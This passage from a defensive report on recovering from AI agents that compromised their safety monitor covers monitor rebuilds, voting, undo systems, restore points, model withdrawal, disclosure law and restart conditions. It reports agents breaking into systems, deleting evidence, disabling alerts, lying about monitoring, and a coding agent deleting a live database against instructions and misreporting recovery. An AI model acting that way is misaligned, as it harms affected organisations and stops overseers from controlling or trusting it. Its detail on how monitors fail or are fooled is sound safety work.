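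An agent may also get back into the monitor much faster than it first got in. If it has kept a working route and needs only an hour to return, a monitor rebuilt every 20 hours will be compromised 95% of the time. Each scheduled rebuild should therefore include new credentials and the latest security fixes. It should also start from weights that staff have reason to trust, because a backdoor in the weights would survive the rebuild.

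Making rebuilds cheaper helps more than fine-tuning the schedule. If a rebuild's cost falls from $2,000 to $500, the best interval between rebuilds is 10 hours and the total cost halves. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) recommends virtual machines for this reason, since staff can restore one from a clean copy in a couple of minutes.

Bowers and colleagues also argue that a defender who moves often enough can make a rational attacker give up. In their example, stealing a company's 10,000 keys costs the attacker $10,000, and replacing the keys slightly more often than every three months makes the theft unprofitable. This is less likely to work on AI agents. An agent trying to finish a task may not consider whether another attempt is worth the effort, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any task in the July tests.

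### Voting among monitors

A monitor can't watch agents while staff are rebuilding it, so frequent rebuilds require more than one monitor. Several monitors can also vote, which prevents a single compromised one from deciding whether an action goes ahead.

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) describes a system of replicas, which are several machines that do the same job. The system restores its replicas regularly, without waiting for signs of trouble. It can survive any number of failures over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third of the replicas fail within the same short period.

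The closest model for a set of monitors is a firewall for power grids and similar infrastructure, described by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*. Each replica checks every message against the same rules, and a message gets through only if enough replicas approve it. The number of replicas needed depends on *f*, the number that may be compromised at once, and *k*, the number that staff may be rebuilding at once:

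1. The compromised replicas must not be able to approve a message by themselves, so approval takes *f* + 1 votes.
2. The healthy replicas must be able to approve a message without the compromised ones, so at least *f* + 1 healthy replicas have to be running.
3. Adding the *f* compromised replicas and the *k* that are being rebuilt gives a total of at least 2*f* + *k* + 1.

With one compromised monitor and one being rebuilt, the company needs four monitors and two votes for approval. Four are enough if the monitors judge each action separately. Services whose replicas must also agree on the order of requests need at least 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 replicas, where *f* is the number compromised and *k* is the number being rebuilt, or six in this case.

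A simple program on a separate network should count the votes, because an agent that controls the count doesn't need to compromise any monitor. Sousa and colleagues rely on a small trusted component of this kind in each replica. They also let replicas report one another, but the system rebuilds a suspect only after *f* + 1 reports. With *f* = 1, that takes two reports, so a single compromised monitor can't force the others offline by accusing them.

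The rule assumes that a healthy replica always judges correctly, which isn't true of AI monitors. Suppose that each healthy monitor wrongly approves 5% of harmful actions, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

| State of the four monitors | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|
| All healthy and running | 1.4% |
| Three healthy, one being rebuilt | 0.7% |
| Two healthy, one compromised, one being rebuilt | up to 9.8% |

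In the last case, the compromised monitor supplies one approval, so a mistake by either healthy monitor lets the action through. That is worse than using a single healthy monitor, but much better than using a single compromised one. Requiring all three monitors to approve would cut the figure to 0.25%, but the compromised monitor could then halt all work by approving nothing.

Voting fails when the monitors share a base model, the general model from which a developer makes more specialised ones. Sousa and colleagues assume that one replica's failure makes another's no more likely, and they try to achieve this by giving the replicas different operating systems and passwords. Four monitors with different instructions but the same base model don't meet this assumption, because a backdoor in that model, or an argument that reliably persuades it, works on all four. A company that planned for one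 compromised monitor then has four at once.

At one compromise per 1,000 hours, each monitor has about a 2% chance of being compromised during a 20-hour interval. If the four monitors are compromised independently, the chance that two or more are compromised in the same interval is about 0.23%. If half of each monitor's risk comes from a shared base model, that chance rises to about 1.1%. If all the risk comes from the shared model, the chance is 2%, and the extra monitors give no protection against compromise.

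Using base models from different developers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the monitors can still share weaknesses, as the results of Griffin and colleagues suggest. Staff can estimate how much two monitors' weaknesses overlap by giving both the same seeded cases and counting the cases that both miss. If each misses 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, both should miss about one case in 400. If both miss one case in 25, the second monitor catches only a fifth of the cases the first one misses.

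Rebuilding does not fix a weakness that all the monitors share either, because each one comes back with the same base model. Sousa and colleagues address the equivalent problem by keeping several operating system images and sometimes restoring a replica from a different one. A company could similarly keep two or three base models ready for its monitors and switch between them at each rebuild. Its seeded tests would then need a separate baseline for each model.

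## Undoing actions, restoring data and withdrawing models

Rebuilding a monitor doesn't undo what agents did while the old one was unreliable. They may have edited files, paid invoices or written code that other people now use. Staff can restore a whole system to an earlier date, but this discards good work along with bad. They can also undo harmful actions one at a time, but only those they know about and can reverse. Most recoveries will need both methods. Staff also have to decide what to do with the model behind the agents and any other models that learned from it.

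### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if staff can return the system to exactly its earlier state. It is compensable if they can't do that but can offset the action with another one. If they can do neither, it is irreversible. The invoice agent might do all three:

| Action | Kind | What staff can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a settings file | Reversible | Restore the saved version | Nothing, if no program used the altered file |
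| Pays a supplier twice | Compensable | Ask for a refund | Fees, a delay, or a supplier who refuses |
| Publishes a password | Irreversible | Replace the password | Whatever a reader did with it first |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in a similar way before agents start work, and requiring explicit permission for any that cannot be offset, such as sending an email. This is useful preparation, but the right category for an action can change. Staff can reverse a deletion only while a copy exists, and can cancel a bank transfer only until the bank sends it. A wrong price in a catalogue is easy to correct until customers place orders at that price. Staff therefore need to check what has happened since each action.

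A single episode can also include both actions that can be undone and actions that can't. On 13 July, agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change. According to OpenAI, the change was never merged and did not reach released software. But the proposal had already triggered an automatic job that sent a signal over the network, and nobody could take that signal back. Agents also downloaded four private repositories, and repairs at Hugging Face could not retrieve those copies.

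Staff shouldn't count an agent's own clean-up as a repair, because it may remove evidence of what else needs undoing. On 19 July, agents deleted workloads and storage volumes they had created inside OpenAI's systems, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests.

### Compensating transactions

The standard method for compensable actions comes from databases. In the 1980s, a long task such as booking several flights could lock the records it used for hours while other tasks waited. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, that release their records as they finish. Each one except the last has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ₋₁, that cancels its effect. The database then guarantees one of two sequences:

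- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the task stops after step *j*

A task that stops after three of its five bookings therefore cancels the third, then the second, then the first.

Compensating for an action means reversing its effect, which can differ from restoring the old value. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that a system can't cancel a seat by restoring the earlier number of reservations, because other customers may have booked since. Similarly, suppose a customer owes the invoice company $2,000, and an agent wrongly applies a $500 discount. The customer then pays $300, which leaves $1,200. Restoring the old balance of $2,000 would erase the payment, while adding back $500 gives the correct balance of $1,700.

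A compensating transaction won't undo what other people did in the meantime. If the customer saw the lower balance and ordered more goods on credit, adding back $500 does not cancel the order. The transaction can also fail, for example because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code or having a programmer fix the problem by hand. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* advises writing each step so that repeating it does no harm, since staff may have to run it again.

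Sagas were designed to handle crashes and programming errors, so they rely on an accurate log of completed steps. If an agent left a payment out of the log, the system won't compensate for it. Staff should build the list of steps from records the agent could not write, such as the bank's, and keep the compensating code where agents can't edit it.

### Selective re-execution

A saga needs somebody to write every compensating step in advance. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), describe a more general system called Retro, which removes an intruder's actions from a computer's history and keeps the legitimate work done since. In normal operation, Retro takes regular snapshots of the files and records which programs read or changed what. Once an administrator has identified the action that let the intruder in, Retro:

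1. returns everything that action changed to an earlier snapshot
2. removes the action from the recorded history
3. finds later actions that depended on the change, and runs them again if their inputs are now different
4. repeats the process for anything those actions affected

Suppose an agent enters the wrong tax rate in the invoice company's settings file at 10:00. At 11:00 a program uses that rate to produce 40 invoices, and at noon a clerk corrects the company's address in the same file. Restoring the 9:00 version would fix the tax rate but lose the clerk's correction. A system like Retro would restore the file, reapply the correction and rerun the program to produce the invoices at the right rate. A program that had read only the company's telephone number from the file would not need to run again, because its input has not changed.

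Skipping unaffected programs saves a great deal of work. In one test, where an intruder had changed a password, Retro had to repair one process instead of 430.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two recorded on a decoy computer, two designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Retro repaired all ten without missing any damage or undoing legitimate changes. About half needed no human help, and in most of the others a person only had to confirm that Retro could ignore a login or network connection. The hardest case was an altered login program, because every later login depended on it and the administrator would have had to redo each session by hand. A compromised monitor presents a similar problem, because every action it cleared depended on its output.

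On a website for submitting conference papers, Retro's detailed record-keeping slowed the computer by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day, although a spare processor core removed almost all of the slowdown. The most demanding workloads ran 89–127% slower and produced 100–150 GB a day, enough to fill a 2 TB disk in about two weeks. Once Retro has deleted the logs from the time of an intrusion, it can't directly undo that intrusion.

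Retro also assumes that the intruder has not tampered with the core of the operating system, the snapshots or the logs. This assumption would have been false on the machine that agents fully controlled at OpenAI on 19 July. Retro repairs only one machine, but *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that repairs several.

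AI agents add a difficulty that was absent in Retro, because a model may choose different actions when it runs again with the same inputs, while an ordinary program usually does the same thing. Staff can replay the recorded actions of an agent they trust, but if they ask it to do the task again, they have to check the result as new work.

### Undo systems for AI agents

Few systems for AI agents include an undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

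An undo function has to deal with both the agent's context, which is the text it works from, and its effects on the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that operators can always roll back the context by cutting off the latest part, but can only partly roll back the effects. Rolling back only the context can cause new damage. For example, if an agent is returned to the moment before a payment, its context no longer shows that it has paid, so it may pay again.

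Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect evidence that agents often repeat actions that have already taken effect. In *UndoBench* (2026), which tests recovery separately from skill at the task, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated external effects in 53% of trials. In another test, LIMBO, leading models repeated a change in 56–74% of cases where it was already under way or had arrived twice. Attaching an identifier to every request, so the receiving service could recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. But Wang and colleagues warn that an agent may word its request differently the second time, so an identifier calculated from the wording may not match. The software around the agent should assign the identifier instead.

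Newer systems try to restore local and remote state together. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's local files and running programs, and records how to reverse each change the agent makes to a remote service. For example, it saves the original rows before the agent alters a database. This added only 1–3% to the time that administration tasks took. Planarian has much less overhead than Retro, but it returns everything to one earlier moment, whereas Retro picks out the bad actions to undo. It also covers only supported operations that pass through it. If an agent found another route to the database, Planarian would have no record of what to reverse.

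SagaLLM (2025) has a model write compensating steps, which repair the effects of its actions, while it plans the task. *POLAR* (2026) instead derives these steps from fixed relations between actions and shows them to the person approving the action. POLAR's approach seems better for agents that developers don't fully trust, because the approver can see beforehand that an action can't be undone.

*ElephantAgent* (2026) comes closest to recovery from a compromise. In its trials, unwanted instructions entered an agent's stored context through outside text. The system checked that nobody had altered its saved history, then had GPT-6 Astra read that history to find where the instructions entered. It restored the last checkpoint before that point and blocked any return to the contaminated state. All ten recoveries succeeded, and the recovery command took about two seconds. But ten trials of a single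 attack can't show how often the auditing model would miss subtler contamination, and that model may itself be under suspicion.

Most undo systems are designed for an agent that made an honest mistake and should try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) and Planarian both give the restored agent information about its earlier attempts so it can do better. After a compromise, that information could include the message that misled the agent. Investigators should keep the information, but a restarted agent should not receive it.

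Restoring an agent to an earlier state may not help. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs of agent systems, mostly on research questions. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. These were ordinary failures judged by a model, so the proportions may differ for a compromise, but the problem also applies to an agent whose training taught it to get round obstacles, because returning it to the previous day's state does not undo that training.

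### Choosing a restore point

When staff can't identify every bad action, they have to restore a copy of the whole system, and a recent copy may already contain the compromise. Suppose investigators at the invoice company know only that the compromise began in the last 10 days, with all times equally likely. Each day of lost work costs $50,000, and restoring a contaminated copy would cost *K*, including further damage and a second recovery.

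If staff restore the copy from *x* days ago, they lose $50,000 × *x* of work. That copy is contaminated if the compromise had already begun, which has a probability of 1 − *x*/10. The expected cost is therefore

50,000*x* + *K*(1 − *x*/10)

Each extra day that staff go back costs $50,000 in lost work and saves *K*/10 on average. If *K* is more than $500,000, each extra day saves more than it costs, so staff should go back to the start of the window. If *K* is less than $500,000, they should use the latest copy and clean up the contamination as they find it.

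| Copy restored | Lost work | Chance of contamination | Expected total if *K* is $200,000 | Expected total if *K* is $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | $0 | 100% | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 5 days old | $250,000 | 50% | $350,000 | $1.25 million |
| 10 days old | $500,000 | 0% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The middle option of going back five days is never the cheapest here, but restoring an intermediate copy can be when investigators have better evidence of when the compromise began. Suppose they estimate from login records that there is an 80% chance it began between three and four days ago, with the other 20% spread evenly over the remaining nine days, and *K* is $1 million. Restoring the four-day-old copy costs $200,000 in lost work and leaves a 13% chance of contamination, for an expected total of about $333,000. Going back all 10 days would cost $500,000. Even a few days of investigators'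 time spent narrowing the window could therefore pay for itself.

*K* will usually be large for a system that helps to control agents, because one surviving foothold can undo the whole recovery. It may be close to zero for a folder of draft marketing text. Staff can choose a different restore point for each system, provided they then check that the systems are still consistent with one another.

Restoring an old backup restores old permissions. If staff restore a 10-day-old login database, user accounts they deleted yesterday will work again, so they need to repeat the deletions before reconnecting it. An accounting database restored from the same date will show invoices the company has since paid as unpaid, so staff should compare it with the bank's records before any agent can make payments.

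### Replaying verified work

After restoring a clean copy, staff can add back any lost work that they can verify from sources the suspect agent could not alter, such as bank statements, customers' own emails, or code that a person wrote and kept elsewhere.

Suppose they can recover 80% of each day's work in this way, and checking and replaying it costs $5,000 a day. They still lose $10,000 of work for each day they go back, so each day costs $15,000 in total instead of $50,000. Returning to the start of the window now costs $150,000 and is the best choice whenever *K* is above that amount. Being able to replay work therefore makes it sensible to go further back.

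This assumes that the replay is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something harmful gets through the checks and contaminates the restored system. If *K* is $2 million, that risk adds $200,000 to the expected cost of replaying, for a total of $350,000. Replaying is still cheaper than losing 10 days of work. If *K* is $10 million, the total rises to $1.15 million, and staff should accept the lost work instead. The two options have the same expected cost when *K* is $3.5 million.

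The risk differs greatly between kinds of work. A clerk can check a customer's payment by comparing the amount and date with the bank statement, but a reviewer may overlook a harmful change in a thousand lines of code. Staff might therefore replay all the payments and rewrite the code that agents produced during the window, particularly if it touches the monitor. They should replay events in their original order, since a refund makes no sense before the payment it refers to.

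### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

Staff shouldn't ask the agent whether a restore point exists and works, because its answer may be wrong. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing a Replit coding agent when it deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives, though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating test databases from live ones.

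The agent may have been wrong about Replit's system, since nothing suggests that it was trying to prevent the data's recovery. In practice, a mistake is as dangerous here as a lie, because a customer who believed the agent might have spent days re-entering records or overwritten the data that a rollback needed. The opposite error, wrongly reporting that a backup is complete, could be worse because staff may then wipe the only good copy.

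In 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS deleted the company's entire customer database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Vallas, a technical director at the security firm Goldilock Secure. The agent was trying to fix what looked like a configuration or credential problem, and it used a credential it had found in an unrelated file, which had far broader access than necessary. Vallas tells the story to argue for physically disconnecting backups, so his presentation calls for some caution, but it is common for a single credential to allow deletion of both the data and the backups.

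Nine seconds is too short for anyone to respond to an alert, and even OpenAI's target of notifying staff within 30 minutes is 200 times as long. Only a safeguard already in place, such as storage that the credential could not open, could have saved the backups. A traditional rule for backups is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept elsewhere. Vallas notes that this rule fails if an agent can still reach the copy that is supposed to be offline. Copies that the same credential can delete should therefore count as one copy.

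A successful restore is the only good evidence that a backup works. Staff should restore the backup to an isolated machine, using an account that no agent has used, and compare some of the records with an outside source. If they do this every month, they will also know in advance how long a restore takes.

### Withdrawing a model

Restoring data leaves the model that caused the damage unchanged. After the July incident, OpenAI locked the weights of its research model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. However, staff overlooked one checkpoint until 29 July, six days after they had reported the whole family shut down, probably because it had little traffic. A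 saved model that nobody is running produces no traffic, so staff also need to search storage systems for files that look like model weights. Comparing file fingerprints will find exact copies, but not copies that have been compressed or converted to another format.

Deciding which models count as related is harder. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different internal model from the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face, so withdrawing only the latter would not have stopped them. Their model was from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra.

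### Descendants and generated data

A model can pass on its behaviour to other models through its weights or its outputs. A new model trained from the suspect model's weights starts with everything the suspect model learned. Developers also train models on text, code and solutions that other models have written, and a suspect model may have produced some of that material months before anyone doubted it.

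Removing anything that looks harmful from such data can fail to make it safe. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the required format, and trained a second copy of the original model on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

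They then repeated the experiment with numbers from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The model trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, for instance by recommending violence. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary model did so less than 1% of the time.

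The effect depended on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights, and it mostly disappeared when they came from different base models. It also disappeared when a model was given the numbers in its instructions instead of being trained on them.

A short calculation explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose both models begin with the same weights, and a small amount of training changes the teacher's by Δ. For a small change, the teacher's outputs on any given inputs shift by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared difference from those outputs, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

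Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, the same change no longer has the same effect on both, and the argument fails.

The proof doesn't cover the many large steps of real training, only a single small one. The experiments were also artificial, since developers rarely train a model only on numbers generated by one other model. Some traits did not transfer. Even so, the effect occurs among models built from the same base, so a developer that builds many models this way should not rely on filtering alone to clean a suspect model's data.

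Staff therefore need a family tree that shows which weights each model started from and which models wrote its training data. They can then decide what to do with each relative of a suspect model:

| Relative | Main danger | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints from the same training run | Same weights, with more of the same training | Quarantine |
| Models trained from its weights | Inherited behaviour | Stop and quarantine |
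| Models with the same base, trained on its outputs | Hidden traits that filtering can miss | Pause, then retrain without the data |
| Models with a different base, trained on its outputs | Harmful content in the data itself | Filter the data, retrain if necessary, and test |
| Checkpoints from before the bad training | Problems that began earlier than anyone thinks | Consider for a rollback |

Choosing a checkpoint to roll back to is like choosing a backup. An earlier checkpoint is less likely to have the problem but loses more training, though developers can replay the training data they have verified. Retraining a large model costs far more than replaying a week of invoices, so developers will be tempted to keep a later model that may have inherited the problem and test it instead. This may be reasonable for a model that sorts customer emails, but it is much harder to justify for a monitor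 because tests can't rule out a hidden fault.

OpenAI plans to do more to identify and filter generated data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. It also plans alignment tests for models that it never releases but uses to teach other models. Both should help, although its announcement does not describe a way to trace everything that a withdrawn model has already written. Developers should also keep transcripts from the exposure window for investigators, and exclude them from training sets until somebody has reviewed them.

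### Deleting or keeping the weights

A developer could go further and delete a suspect model's weights. Nobody could then steal the model, restart it by mistake or train another model from it. This matters most for a model that is good at breaking into computers, since a thief could run it without the developer's safeguards.

But deleting a model's weights permanently destroys evidence. Investigators may want to rerun the model from a point in the incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Developers can also use the model to test whether a new monitor would catch the same behaviour, or compare it with a later model derived from it that has begun to act strangely. Transcripts cannot replace these experiments, because they show only what the model did in situations that arose.

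Deleting every copy is also difficult. An order on 23 July to delete all known copies would not have covered the checkpoint that OpenAI found on 29 July. Encryption makes deletion easier, because destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, but an unencrypted copy that staff have overlooked would still work.

Quarantining the weights is usually the better choice at first, provided the quarantine is strong. The company should not keep the key to the weights in its ordinary store of secrets, because agents may get into that store, as they did at OpenAI on 19 July. Two people from different teams could each hold part of the key, so that neither can unlock the model alone. Staff should treat anything the model writes during approved experiments as suspect data too.

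The developer should also set a date for reviewing the decision to keep the weights, because their value as evidence falls as investigators finish their work, while the risk of theft continues. If the model has dangerous skills and nobody has a specific experiment left to run, deleting it becomes the better choice. A developer that can't isolate the weights properly should delete them sooner, after letting outside investigators do their most important tests.

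## Notifying others and deciding when to restart

Staff should start warning other organisations while they are still cutting off the agents' access, before they know the whole story, since a mistaken warning wastes only some of the recipient's time. They should require much stronger evidence before restarting the agents, because restarting them too soon can repeat the incident.

### Whom to tell, and how sure to be

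How sure staff need to be before sending a warning depends on what the recipient can do with it. Suppose replacing some credentials would cost another company $5,000 in staff time, and doing so promptly would save $500,000 if agents hold them. The warning is then worth sending if the chance that agents hold them is above 1%. A public statement about why the agents acted as they did calls for more certainty, because it is harder to take back and few recipients can act on it that day.

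| Recipient | When | How sure to be |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems or credentials agents may have reached | Within hours | Reasonable suspicion |
| Makers of software with a flaw that agents used | As soon as staff can describe the flaw | Clear evidence of the flaw, sent privately |
| Authorities | By the legal deadline, or sooner if lives are at risk | Reasonable belief, corrected later |
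| Other developers and the public | Once affected organisations have had a chance to act | Confirmed events, with causes marked as preliminary |

On 6 July, the day after responders found that agents had taken over the shared software service, OpenAI told its maker, JFrog, about a flaw. OpenAI later reported the other flaws and helped JFrog check its patches. In one of the incidents at Anthropic, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic gave PyPI's team technical details for recognising the activity.

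A compromised monitor leaves a further group of organisations whose data agents could have reached during the exposure window, with no evidence of whether they did. Staff can list these organisations from the reach map and should set a date by which they will either clear each one or tell it that they can't. Without that date, a customer can go uninformed for months while the investigation continues. Notices should go out-of-band, since any agent that can read an email listing stolen credentials could use them.

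### Three timelines from July 2026

The three companies moved at different speeds once they had recognised an incident:

| Company | Recognised the incident | Told affected organisations | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | By 13 July | Still assessing who was affected on 16 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 21 July |
| Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |

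Anthropic found its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected companies the following Monday. As far as Anthropic could establish, the companies hadn't noticed the break-ins, so they had no other reason to replace stolen credentials that weekend. The delay was short compared with the months that had passed since the earliest of the three incidents, in April. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, nine days after agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets. It was still notifying others a week later. On 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack.

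The two companies connected their cases because each shared information before it was certain. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing which model had attacked it. It advised users to replace their access tokens, reported the attack to the police, and said which questions about customer data were still open. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials found in its agents' files, though it could not yet explain how they got there. Hugging Face's reply about matching credentials and addresses linked the two investigations. Had OpenAI waited for an explanation before making contact, it would have delayed getting the evidence it needed to find one.

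OpenAI's inquiry as a customer on 17 July had not revealed the link, because it concerned the safety of OpenAI's own data. An AI developer that had run a large hacking test that week could have asked for the attackers' addresses and searched its own network records for them. This would be a sensible routine for any developer after a public report of an attack by unidentified agents.

Early accounts are often wrong about why agents acted as they did. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR later concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic also had to correct its first account, which had called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Disclosing quickly was still right, but the companies could have published what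 the agents did and whom it affected, and left the reasons for later.

Publishing also warns other developers. OpenAI's announcement, for example, prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also have a private channel, having agreed through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how they use this channel.

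### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

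Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. The fourth needs no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that:

- this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour
- it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, including unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of human control

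A first report can be short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers can amend it later, so an unfinished investigation is no reason to miss the deadline. They file it confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, which should protect an honest early account that turns out to be wrong.

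New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) still showed that date when checked in November. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California, but New York's reporting deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident from when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has, so they can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

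The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The July 2025 version of the accompanying code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily, gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

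To see how these rules differ, suppose that a large developer sells its models in California, New York and the EU. On Monday, 1 February 2027, its staff discover that an agent doing internal coding work disconnected its monitor nine days earlier. At 9:00 on Wednesday, they find that the agent then broke into a payment company that handles billions of dollars a day. It moved no money and hurt nobody. The likely deadlines depend on whether the agent lied about the monitor:

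| What staff find | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lied about the monitor but did nothing else | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| The agent lied and broke into the payment company | 18 February | 9:00 on 6 February | 8 February |
| The agent broke in, but had disconnected the monitor by mistake and hid nothing | Probably no report | Probably no report | 8 February |

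In the first row, the deception is clear, but staff would struggle to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The third row has the same risk as the second, but the agent deceived nobody and the actual harm is too small for the other three definitions. The state laws are therefore a poor guide to how serious a compromised monitor is. The exposure window lasts nine days in every row, and staff need to call the payment company on Wednesday morning whatever the agent intended.

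On this reading, neither of OpenAI's October incidents clearly required a report. The agent that disabled alerts had misapplied an instruction, and the one that lied was doing ordinary coding.

A developer also could not safely assume that the exemption for evaluations would cover a case like July's, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and arguably not the deception of a developer's monitors. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would exempt far more. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report a model that hides its actions from monitoring, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". That wording would probably exclude the July incident, which the bill's sponsors cited as a reason for the bill.

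### What an outside investigation can settle

An outside investigation can make a developer's account more believable, but only on the questions the investigators are allowed to examine. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. Most of these questions are about behaviour, and investigators can answer them fairly well from transcripts.

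METR's report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. The period it covered, which OpenAI chose, ended on 13 July, before agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report is therefore not evidence that OpenAI was ready to restart, or that its monitoring was sound after that date.

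The investigators also had limited access: they could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the main model to test whether it would behave the same way again. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the general terms of the inquiry. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

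METR also disclosed that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. This pressure is a drawback of voluntary investigations, because investigators know that a developer can end the relationship.

OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's lawyers, which may be useful to OpenAI but gives outsiders less to rely on than a report the investigators publish themselves.

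Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for its own incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is particularly valuable because Anthropic's first search missed the January incident.

Investigators would need another set of powers for a decision about restarting, because they would have to run their own seeded tests on the rebuilt monitor, watch staff stop the agents, and try old credentials. Six days might well be enough for this, since it doesn't require reading a thousand transcripts.

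### Conditions for a restart

A fixed pause, like OpenAI's two weeks, is easy to announce but may end before the repair is finished. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that companies should instead give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. The article adds that there is no guarantee they will, given the market pressure to resume.

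Conditions that somebody can fail are harder to wave through. After a monitor has been compromised, a developer could require all five of these:

| Condition | Evidence that meets it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Staff have found the cause, or at least bounded it | They can reproduce the failure on an isolated copy, and the repair prevents it. If they can't find the cause, they have closed every route the agent could have used | The agent's old requests no longer work |
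| Staff have removed the footholds | Every old credential fails when somebody tries it, and every remaining account is on an approved list | Staff have deleted the accounts they knew about |
| The rebuilt monitor works | It catches at least 188 of 200 new seeded cases, and the severe ones page the person on call | Its files match their fingerprints |
| Staff can stop agents faster than before | An unannounced drill stops every agent within the limit, and network and computing records confirm it | The stop command reports success |
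| Somebody independent approves | A person whose work does not depend on the restart has seen the results and had the power to refuse | The research director signs |

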